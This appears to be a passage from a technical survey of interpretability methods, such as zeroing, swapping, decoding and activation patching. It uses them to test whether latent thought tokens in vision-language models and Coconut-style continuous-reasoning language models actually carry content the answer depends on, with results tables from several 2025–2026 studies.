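| Thought tokens | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn, fine-tuned | Monet, fine-tuned | Monet, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 78 | 76 | 83 |
| Unrelated region | 64 | 73 | 78 | 75 | 81 |
| Noise | 61 | 74 | 80 | 71 | 82 |
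| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 79 | 41 | 85 |
| Skipped | 60 | 78 | 79 | 78 | 83 |
| Oracle | 63 | 77 | 79 | 77 | 86 |

Every model performs as well with at least one uninformative replacement as it does with its own tokens. Zeros do no harm or even help slightly in most columns, but they lower the fine-tuned Monet's score by 35 points. Since the same model scores no lower when it skips its thoughts, the zeros must have disrupted it.

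Viveiros and colleagues also measured how much attention the thought tokens receive from the words that follow them. In LanteRn, the share was 0.5% with the model's own thought tokens and 2.2% with zeros in their place. In the version of Monet trained with reinforcement learning, zeroing raised the share from 1.9% to 7.1%. The section on where to write the zero describes this side effect.

### Why the models had little reason to read the tokens

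Viveiros and colleagues attribute the weak dependence on thought tokens to the training data. The intermediate pictures are mostly crops of the original, so they add no information to it. To test this explanation, they trained a LanteRn model on the same questions with pause tokens, uninformative placeholders that provide the same number of extra positions. This model scored 79%, the same as a LanteRn model given oracle tokens.

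They then hid the relevant region in the input image but kept it in the intermediate picture. A model trained on these data scored 75% with oracle tokens and 59% to 61% when uninformative tokens replaced them. LanteRn can therefore learn to use thought tokens when it has no other source for the information.

In a less artificial task, the model saw a Tetris-like shape before and after a rotation and had to apply the same rotation to another shape. The intermediate picture showed the result. Choosing among four options at random gives 25%. After training, the model scored:

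| Thought tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 86 |
| The model's own | 33 |
| From another question's intermediate picture | 30 |
| Noise | 26 |
| Zeros | 25 |
| Separate model trained with pause tokens | 34 |

Replacing this model's own thought tokens with those from another question lowers its score by only 3 points. The model scores 86% when given oracle tokens, so it can use the content of thought tokens, but the ones it produces are poor. A small change after replacement can therefore mean either that the network doesn't use the content or that the content wasn't very useful, and oracle injection helps to separate the two.

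The original models seem to have both problems. Oracle tokens raise their accuracy by at most 4 points, and the tokens they produce are nearly alike. In the fine-tuned LanteRn, thoughts for different VisCoT questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.60 for the oracle tokens. Swapping such a model's own tokens between questions would be a weak test because it would barely change the input. Replacing them with tokens computed from an unrelated crop changes the input more.

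### Identical, noisy and near-zero tokens

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, reached a similar result with different replacements. They replaced every thought token in Monet, across all questions, with the same vector. On three benchmarks that test perception of detailed pictures, accuracy changed from 82.7% to 83.3% (V\*), 71.1% to 70.1% (HR-Bench-4K) and 46.9% to 46.2% (MME-RealWorld-Lite).

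In Mirage, they compared two stages of training on the planning task:

| Thought tokens | Mirage, stage 1 (%) | Mirage, stage 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 64.2 | 77.0 |
| One identical vector | 64.0 | 77.2 |
| Own tokens plus noise | 64.0 | 76.7 |
| Matched noise | 64.5 | 76.2 |
| Small values near zero | 65.0 | 35.5 |

The near-zero tokens didn't lower the score in stage 1 but lowered it by 41.5 points in stage 2, where Li and colleagues found that they made the model repeat itself. Repetition is a breakdown in writing the answer, and the results with matched noise show that the missing content didn't cause it. The same kind of breakdown may explain why Mirage scored below chance on the depth pictures.

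To test what the tokens contain, Li and colleagues took Monet's thoughts from V\* and asked 30 new questions about the same objects. With the thoughts as its only visual input, Monet did worse than models that guessed from the text. With the original image, it answered 76.7% correctly. The sample was small, and Monet had not been trained to answer from thoughts alone, so the poor score could partly reflect an unfamiliar task.

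Li and colleagues also trained CapImagine, a model that describes its visual thoughts in words. When another language model rewrote these descriptions to support a wrong answer, accuracy on V\* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. They cite this as evidence that written thoughts affect the answer much more than latent ones. The comparison is uneven because the rewritten text supports a wrong answer, while an identical vector only lacks information. An irrelevant description would have been a closer match to the identical vector.

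### Separating the contents from the markers

Guo and colleagues tested the effects of the thought tokens and the markers around them separately. They used six versions of three methods, including their own, MVH, which they designed to give the tokens useful visual content. Replacing the tokens' contents with zeros, random vectors or fixed vectors changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. Zeroing only the markers lowered average accuracy by 58.5 points in one version of MVH and 65.1 in one version of ILVR. Both versions then kept starting new blocks of thoughts without finishing an answer.

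An experimenter who zeroed the whole block, including the markers, could easily attribute this collapse to lost visual information. The markers matter a great deal in some models but very little in others. Zeroing them in Monet and a later version of ILVR lowered scores by no more than 2 points.

### One harmless replacement outweighs several harmful ones

Unchanged accuracy after a replacement is easier to interpret than a drop. If a model scores as well with an uninformative replacement as with its own visual thought tokens, it evidently didn't need their content to reach that score. A drop could mean that the content mattered or that the replacement disrupted the network.

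Let $A_{\text{own}}$ be the accuracy with the model's own tokens and $A_u$ the accuracy with an uninformative replacement $u$. The part of the accuracy that needs the content is at most

$$A_{\text{own}} - \max_u A_u$$

where the maximum covers every uninformative replacement that the experimenter tried. This follows the same logic as the best constant in the section on replacements.

Viveiros and colleagues provide a striking case with the fine-tuned Monet on GQA, a collection of questions that require several steps of reasoning. The model scored 70.2% with its own tokens:

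| Replacement | Accuracy (%) | Most that the content could contribute (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped | 33.1 | 37.1 |
| Zeros | 33.8 | 36.4 |
| Noise | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Unrelated region | 69.8 | 0.4 |

Monet needs ordinary-looking tokens in the visual-thought positions, but they don't have to be about the right picture. Using tokens from an unrelated region reduces the possible contribution to 0.4 points. The first three tests all show a large loss, so a researcher who had run only those would probably feel confident that Monet needs its visual thoughts.

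*UniVLR* (2026) shows the risk of treating a fall in accuracy as proof that a model uses its visual thoughts. The paper reports that zeroing these tokens lowered its model's score on one part of HR-Bench-8K from 58.8 to 53.2, and that repeating the first token lowered the score on another part from 78.8 to 73.0. It concludes that the tokens directly affect the answer. But Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, tested the same model with tokens from a blank image, tokens from an example with a different answer, and noise of the same length. Accuracy changed by at most half a point. The content may matter more on some benchmarks than on others, but the zeroing result can't establish that it matters at all.

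Each $A_u$ has a sampling error, so the maximum of the four scores tends to overestimate how well the model does without the content. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing the best replacement on one set of questions and measuring its accuracy on another.

A significance test on a small benchmark can easily miss a real difference. Viveiros and colleagues compared the models' own tokens with all four uninformative replacements in 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The model's own tokens did not do significantly better than all four replacements in any combination. But V\* has only 191 questions. If a replacement turns 38 answers from right to wrong or the reverse, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √38/191, or 3.2 points, so the test would usually miss a true loss of 3 points. With 3,000 VisCoT questions and the same share of changes, the standard error is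 √600/3,000, or 0.8 points. The VisCoT results are therefore much stronger evidence of no effect than the V\* results.

Replacing thought tokens can also have no effect because the model produced none to replace. ILVR scored 83.9% on GQA in all five conditions, but it emitted thought tokens for only 1.1% of the questions. Any report of no change should include how often the model produced the tokens.

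### The image as a second route

The asymmetry argument shows whether the model needs the content of its thought tokens, but a model can use content that it doesn't need. Suppose that, in a question with two options, the image adds 2 to the log-odds of the right answer and the thought tokens add 1. The total of 3 gives the right answer a probability of 95%. With uninformative tokens, the total falls to 2 and the probability to 88%. With misleading tokens that subtract 1, the total falls to 1 and the probability to 73%. The right answer remains the more probable option in all three cases, so accuracy doesn't change, even though the original tokens supplied a third of the evidence.

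Measuring probabilities would reveal this. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) replaces one latent position at a time, keeps the others fixed, and records the drop in log-probability of the correct answer across 1,000 BLINK questions.

Another test removes the image but keeps the thoughts it produced. Guo and colleagues ran their MVH model with the image, saved its thought tokens and inserted them into a run with a blank image. Accuracy was 84.5% with the image, 22.8% without it and 27.6% with the saved tokens. The tokens therefore recovered 4.8 of the 61.7 points lost, or 7.8%. Guo and colleagues treat this as supporting evidence only, because few examples were usable. A blank image is also an unusual input that may conflict with the tokens, so the test could underestimate what they contain.

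Park and colleagues built a model that can't use the image as a second route. Their model, CVRR, lets the question's hidden states take in information from the image over several steps, then removes the image and all other states computed from it. The answer can depend on the image only through the final state. On V\*, the replacements now have large effects:

| Final state | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with the image route restored (%) |
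|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 81.2 | – |
| Computed from a blank image | 36.1 | – |
| Noise of the same length | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| From an example with a different answer | 14.0 | 17.4 |

This is a positive control, because it shows that replacement tests can detect dependence on content when the model has no other way to get it. With noise, the model scores about as well as it would from the question alone, since the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 35.6% when its upper layers received only text. A state from another example lowers the score further because it supplies the wrong content.

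Swapping the state also replaces information about the question, so Park and colleagues repeated the test with pairs of pictures that share a question. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 26.7%, well below the 50.0% that the model reached with no image information. The answers must therefore have depended on the state's information about the picture.

Restoring the image route recovered only part of the loss, but CVRR was not trained with that route. An ordinary vision-language model is trained with it, so it can probably compensate much better.

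Park and colleagues also retrained six existing methods so that only the thought tokens could carry image information to the answer. None scored above 39.8% on V\*, although the same methods reach 75.9% to 82.7% with the image available. The result suggests that these training methods don't put enough visual information into the tokens. It doesn't directly show how much the original models use their thought tokens, because retraining changed the weights.

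### Changed answers behind an equal average

Mirage answered 305 of 400 planning questions correctly with its own tokens and 305 with matched noise. Changes in opposite directions cancel in these totals, so the noise could have switched as many as 190 answers, 95 from right to wrong and 95 from wrong to right.

*CALR* (2026), a study of continuous reasoning in language models, measures how often a model keeps its original answer to a problem, right or wrong, when given another problem's latent tokens. A high unchanged-answer rate is much better evidence that the tokens had little effect than equal average accuracy is.

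Guo and colleagues examine the questions on which thought tokens seem to help, meaning those a model answers correctly with the tokens and incorrectly without them. In most versions of MVH and ILVR, keeping the markers but removing everything between them preserved 78% to 100% of these correct answers. So the small average effect of replacing the contents doesn't seem to mask a group of questions that depend heavily on them, at least in those versions. Monet after reinforcement learning was an exception.

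They also inserted thoughts from one example into another and checked whether the model switched to the donor's answer. It switched in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases, below the 25% expected by chance. Many answers could change without matching the donor's, so this test measures whether specific information transfers, while the unchanged-answer rate measures any effect on the answer.

### Help that came during training

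Replacing tokens in a trained model can't show whether training with them was useful. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 58.9% on the depth pictures after training without depth tokens and 68.5% after training with continuous ones. Replacing the continuous tokens with random ones lowered the score to 67.2%, which is still 8.3 points higher than after training without depth tokens. Learning to predict depth may have improved the model's weights, or the extra positions may have helped.

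The size of this gain is uncertain, because 68.5% is the best of twelve continuous versions with different encoders and numbers of tokens. The others ranged from 54.6% to 68.3%, and three of the twelve did worse than the model without depth tokens. In LLaVA, the best continuous version scored 74.5%, below the 76.7% scored without depth tokens.

Skipping the tokens in the trained model would show whether it still needs the extra positions. To find out whether the visual targets improved the weights, the experimenter has to train a second model on the same questions with pause tokens and compare the two. Viveiros and colleagues made this comparison with LanteRn's original training data and found no advantage for the visual targets, even when they supplied the oracle tokens at test time.

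## Checking ablation against decoding and swapping in continuous reasoning

Most of the visual thought tokens in the previous section were replaceable. Results are more varied for language models that reason about text in continuous vectors, and different tests of the same token can support different conclusions. An experimenter can read information from a thought token, remove the token, or replace it with the corresponding token from another problem. A token may hold a readable intermediate result that the answer doesn't depend on, or zeroing it may collapse the output even though the token's content is irrelevant.

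### How Coconut replaces written steps

Coconut, the method of Hao and colleagues from the first section, feeds a language model's last hidden state back as its next input instead of converting it into a word. The input at position $t$ is

$$e_t = \begin{cases} E[x_t] & \text{if position } t \text{ holds a word } x_t \\ h_{t-1} & \text{if it holds a thought} \end{cases}$$

where $E[x_t]$ is the word's vector and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state at the top of the previous position. One marker starts the thoughts, a fixed number of them follow, and another marker returns the model to words. Hao and colleagues suggested that a thought can hold several possible next steps at once, because the model doesn't have to settle on one word.

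Training begins with written solutions and replaces their steps with continuous thoughts in stages. A related method, CODI, trains a written-reasoning version of the model alongside the continuous one and trains their hidden states to match just before the answer. As in the visual models, the question stays visible throughout.

### Reading the steps of a solution

Vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, multiplies a hidden state by the model's output matrix and lists the words with the highest scores. It suits Coconut because a thought is the vector that the model would otherwise have turned into a word. However, it finds only content that resembles a single vocabulary entry. A linear probe can find other kinds of content, but because researchers train it on labelled examples, it may combine information that the model never combines.

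Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, used vocabulary projection to look for whole solutions. They trained GPT-2 Small with six thoughts on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and took the ten highest-scoring words at each position. One problem asks how long it takes to solve three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Their program starts from 70 at the answer, looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, and then looks for the numbers that produce those. It found a complete correct solution at these rates, in per cent:

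| Problems and search | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly, numbers in the question count as found | 93 | 71 |
| Answered correctly, every number must appear in the thoughts | 65 | 8 |
| Answered wrongly, numbers in the question count as found | 36 | 24 |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that when the models solve these problems correctly, they use the expected steps. As a control, they searched for solutions to five other problems of the same length and found at least one only 7% of the time in Coconut and 2% in CODI. But a solution to another problem usually ends in a different number, so the search may fail at its first step. A harder control would be to search for wrong steps that lead to the right answer.

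The search also creates part of the gap between right and wrong answers. For a wrong answer, it can begin only if the correct number is among the ten candidates at the answer position, which was true for 46.5% of Coconut's errors and 49.9% of CODI's. If the published rates count all errors, the search found the solution in about 77% of the Coconut errors where it could begin and about 48% of the CODI ones. The models seem to represent the correct steps fairly often even when they answer wrongly.

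Similar patterns can appear without the mechanism thought to produce them. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a control on Coconut's curriculum with learned pause tokens in place of the fed-back hidden states. Intermediate results were easier to read from its pause tokens than from CODI's thoughts. They also tested on ProsQA, logic puzzles in which the model follows chains of statements such as "every A is a B" to decide between two categories. Hao and colleagues had found that Coconut's probabilities for candidate categories looked like a search through several paths at once. The control shows the same pattern without feeding anything back. The decoded numbers can still be meaningful, because the pause positions can compute intermediate results by attending to the question, but they aren't evidence for the feedback loop.

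### Removing the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts from trained GPT-2 Small models and measured accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Logic, intact | Logic, removed | Arithmetic, intact | Arithmetic, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with training stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

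Coconut's thoughts are unnecessary for the logic puzzles but important for arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the same difference when they inserted the end marker early. The models usually reached their final answer on the logic tasks with no thoughts, but they needed half to two-thirds of the thoughts on arithmetic.

Training with thoughts may still have helped on logic. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments, GPT-2 Small scored 76.0% on ProsQA when trained to answer immediately and 98.0% when trained as Coconut. If Coconut keeps that advantage with its thoughts removed, as the table suggests, the benefit must come from training.

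The 28-point fall in arithmetic probably overstates what the thoughts contribute. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a GPT-2 Small to answer arithmetic problems immediately, and it scored 16.8%, compared with 7.7% for Coconut without its thoughts. Some of the loss may therefore come from putting Coconut in a situation it wasn't trained for. By this rough comparison, the thoughts contribute about 19 points.

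Removing thoughts from the model in the last row of the table raises its score to nearly the 41.9% of a model trained to reason in words. This may be because the model writes out the steps when the thoughts are missing, since its training mixed in other stages of the curriculum, some of which still contained written steps.

### Swapping that changes the answer

Removal takes away the thoughts' content and their positions together. Swapping keeps the positions filled with real thoughts, and a well-designed swap also predicts the new answer. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a small CODI model on a task that makes this possible. Given $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the model has to compute

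$$s_2 = x_1x_2 + 1 \pmod{50}, \qquad s_3 = s_2x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value $s_2$ is 13 and the answer is 16. For 2, 10 and 5, $s_2$ is 21 and the answer is 6. Both problems have the same last number, so if the thoughts carry $s_2$, swapping the second problem's thoughts into the first should change the first problem's answer from 16 to 6.

Liang and Pan swapped positions between matched problems of this kind, and the prediction flipped mainly when they swapped the start marker or one of the first two thoughts. In a related test, they changed $x_2$ and then restored the original internal values at one position. This recovered up to 100% of the answers at the start marker, around 80% at the first thought and 70% at the second, but none at later thoughts, even though $s_2$ was readable from all six.

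When Liang and Pan let the answer attend to only one of the thoughts and markers, any one of the first four thoughts was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The third and fourth thoughts therefore hold a copy of $s_2$ that the model can use. Restoring only one of these two thoughts probably fails because the earlier thoughts still supply the wrong value. When several tokens hold the same information, the experimenter should swap them all together.

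Results from Aswal and colleagues on GSM8K support this. They ran the model on a problem with a different answer, inserted internal values from the original problem, and measured how much of the original output came back:

$$1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{patched})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{other problem})}$$

If the two divergences are 0.5 and 2, the patch recovers 75% of the output. Patching one thought recovered little in Coconut and CODI, while patching all the thoughts together recovered more than any other choice of positions. Patching thoughts recovered nothing on the logic puzzles.

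Aswal and colleagues argue that thoughts aren't simply used or unused, because amplifying certain directions in Coconut's thoughts also changed its answers on the logic puzzles. They had to amplify those directions by up to a hundred times, so this shows that the thoughts can influence the answer but not that they ordinarily do.

### Swapping that changes little

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, reach a much more sceptical conclusion. They trained four larger models to use five Coconut thoughts, then exchanged thoughts between questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. For comparison, they did the same with written reasoning. The table gives accuracy and the share of answers that changed, in per cent:

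| Model | Thoughts: own | Thoughts: swapped | Answers changed | Written: own | Written: swapped | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 | 62.8 | 43.4 | 52.8 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 39.7 | 40.6 | 7.8 | 75.2 | 25.3 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3 | 69.9 | 11.4 | 75.2 | 37.3 | 62.3 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.9 |

The models don't need the thoughts generated for the right question to reach about the same accuracy. But between 8% and 23% of answers changed, so the thoughts may have some influence that average accuracy doesn't show. Putting each model's own thoughts back unchanged would show how many answers change for other reasons.

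The comparison with written reasoning is not entirely fair, because a written solution often states its answer. A model that receives another question's solution may copy the letter, which would be right about a quarter of the time. Two of the models scored close to 25% after the swap.

The thoughts were also unlikely to matter on this task. Zhang, Tang and colleagues had trained these models on ProntoQA, another set of logic puzzles, rather than on exam questions. ProntoQA is also one of the tasks on which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut needs no thoughts.

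In another test, Zhang, Tang and colleagues shifted the vectors in a direction meant to change the personality an answer expresses. In LLaMA 3 8B, shifting the written reasoning raised the success rate from 26% to 100%, while shifting the thoughts raised it only from 3% to 3.75%. This also suggests the thoughts have little influence, but expressing a personality isn't a reasoning task.

They also tested whether Coconut learns shortcuts. In one experiment, they added a passage to each training question that hinted at the answer. The trained model scored nearly 100% when the passage favoured the right answer, 13% without a passage and nearly zero when the passage favoured a wrong answer. A model trained without such hints stayed slightly above 60%. In another experiment, they made option C correct for 75% of the training questions. About 70% of the trained model's errors were then C, compared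 with roughly 30% normally.

These experiments show that Coconut training doesn't prevent shortcuts, but not that thoughts cause them, because any model might learn to rely on such a dependable hint. Zhang, Tang and colleagues point out that reliance on the hints rose sharply in the second round of training, when the first thoughts appeared. But the model had also seen more hints by then. Training a written-reasoning model on the same data for as long would separate the two explanations.

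### When thoughts from different inputs are nearly identical

A swap is a weak test if the thoughts barely differ between problems, as with LanteRn in the previous section. In *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) found this lack of variation, which they call feature collapse, when they trained Coconut on Llama-3.1-8B. They plotted the thoughts for 20 problems along the three directions in which the vectors varied most. After two steps, thoughts from different problems had moved to almost the same point. Coconut averaged 41.5% accuracy on four mathematics tests with this model and 50.3% with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

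Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to feeding hidden states into a network whose usual inputs are word vectors. The mismatch should be worse in the 8-billion-parameter model, which uses separate matrices for input and output words. To fix this, they mix each hidden state with an average of the word vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. Thoughts from different problems then stayed apart in the plot. Ignoring these thoughts at test time lowered average accuracy by 6.5 points in the larger model and 9.1 in the smaller one.

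The higher the cosine similarity between two vectors, the less swapping one for the other changes the input. If both have length 1 and their similarity is $c$, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$. A swap therefore moves the input by 0.14 at a similarity of 0.99 and by 0.89 at 0.60. Random noise of the same length is usually almost at right angles to the original vector, so replacing the vector with it moves the input by about 1.41, ten times as far as a swap at 0.99.

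The experimenter can measure the spread before swapping anything. Normalise the $N$ thoughts at one position to length 1, call them $u_n$ and their mean $\bar{u}$, and compute

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|u_n-\bar{u}\|^2 = 1-\|\bar{u}\|^2$$

This is the share of the squared length that varies between inputs. When there are many inputs, it is close to one minus their average similarity, so an average similarity of 0.99 means a share of about 1%. Each position needs its own calculation, because thoughts at different positions may differ from each other even if the thought at each position is the same for every problem.

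A small spread doesn't prove that the content is missing. As with DINOv2's registers, the experimenter should repeat the measurement after layer normalisation, and also train a probe on what remains after subtracting the mean. If the probe can identify the problem's intermediate result, the thoughts still contain usable information. Swapping between the problems with the most different thoughts would then be a fairer test.

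### One pattern, two conclusions

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) found that a chess-playing model's latent thoughts were nearly identical and that replacing them with zeros strongly affected its output. Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B to explain a position in five sections and choose a move, then replaced the first two sections with four latent thoughts. Reinforcement learning, which gave the lowest reward to illegal moves and false claims of checkmate, then raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61% and reduced false checkmate claims from 19 in 100 positions to none. The model did not choose the best move more often than before.

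Kshirsagar then made the same changes to the thoughts in both versions. The table shows the share of legal moves in per cent, with a larger repetition for the later version:

| Thoughts | Before reinforcement learning (100 positions) | After (100 positions) | After (1,000 positions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One average vector | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Noise of the same length | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
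| Removed | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Replaced with padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning improved the model's weights and made it more robust to disruption, without making it rely on what the thoughts contain. The evidence for this is strong. Noise changes the input substantially but did no measurable harm in either version, and removing the thoughts entirely lowered performance by only 2 points in the larger sample. The average similarity of the thoughts between board positions was 0.992 both before and after reinforcement learning.

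Kshirsagar also used a refined version of vocabulary projection to look for chess content in the thoughts. In an earlier test on written explanations, the tool had identified the next piece about 94% of the time, but it found nothing coherent in the thoughts. The earlier test makes this null result more convincing, although the tool could detect only the names of pieces, not squares or whole moves.

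The zero row mostly shows the model failing to write a usable answer. In the larger sample, only 19% of outputs had a readable move after zeroing. Of those moves, 59% were legal, about the same as with the model's own thoughts. The readable cases may come from easier positions, but these figures are no evidence that zeroing removed knowledge of chess.

Kshirsagar's experiment doesn't fully support the claim that the gain lies in the weights and not in the thoughts. The model still writes three sections of reasoning before it moves, and Kshirsagar didn't remove or swap those. Reinforcement learning may have improved this written reasoning, and the gain at test time would then depend on it. The thoughts had also become nearly identical before reinforcement learning began, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model with more varied thoughts would use them. Each version comes from a single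 training run.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, found a similar ordering in mathematics but drew the opposite conclusion. Their model, Switch, is based on Qwen3-8B and determines when to stop writing and use thoughts. They selected problems that it had solved with thoughts, so its original accuracy was 100%. Zeroing the thoughts lowered this to 33.3%, skipping them to 81.0%, and replacing them with random vectors of the same length to 90.5%. They conclude that the thoughts perform important computation specific to the problem.

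Their best evidence is that skipping and random vectors both lowered the score somewhat, and that the first thought in a trigonometry problem resembled words such as "angle" and "arc". But the random vectors contained nothing about the problem, so by the reasoning in the previous section, the content accounts for at most 9.5 of the 66.7 points lost to zeroing. Even that may be too high, because the selected problems were all answered correctly initially, so any variation between runs could only lower the score. The percentages also match 14, 4 and 2 errors among 21 problems. If there were 21 problems, skipping and random vectors differ by only two answers.

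The evidence that thoughts carry content is strongest in small models that solve arithmetic without writing down any steps. These models need an intermediate number to get the answer, and the thoughts are the most convenient place to compute it. The models in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* could answer from the question alone, while the chess model and Switch both do much of their reasoning in words. The groups also differ in model size, so it isn't clear how much each difference matters.

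Where the swap is made may matter too. The chess experiment and the exam-question swaps changed only the vectors that enter the thought positions, and later layers can refill those positions with information from the question. Liang and Pan, like Aswal and colleagues, replaced values inside the network, which removes more of this information. Running both kinds of swap on the same model would make them easier to compare.

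### What each combination of results allows

In the table below, swaps count as changing the answer only if they change it more often than putting the token's own vector back does. The reading is better supported when the answer changes to the one the donor's content predicts, because a mismatched token can also change the answer by disrupting the network. If a swap has no effect, the experimenter should check the spread of the tokens and try swapping them together before accepting the reading.

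| Decodable? | Does zeroing harm? | Does swapping change the answer? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The answer probably depends on the token's content, though not necessarily on the part that was decoded |
| Yes | Yes | No | The position may need an ordinary vector, while the answer doesn't need this content or gets it elsewhere too |
| Yes | No | Yes | The content influences the answer when present, but the network can manage without it |
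| Yes | No | No | The information is there, but the answer doesn't need it from this token |
| No | Yes | Yes | The answer may depend on content that the decoding method can't read |
| No | Yes | No | The zeros probably disrupted the network, as in the chess model |
| No | No | Yes | Unread content may influence the answer, or the swapped token may mislead the network where zeros don't |
| No | No | No | The token has no detectable role in this task, though training with it may have helped |
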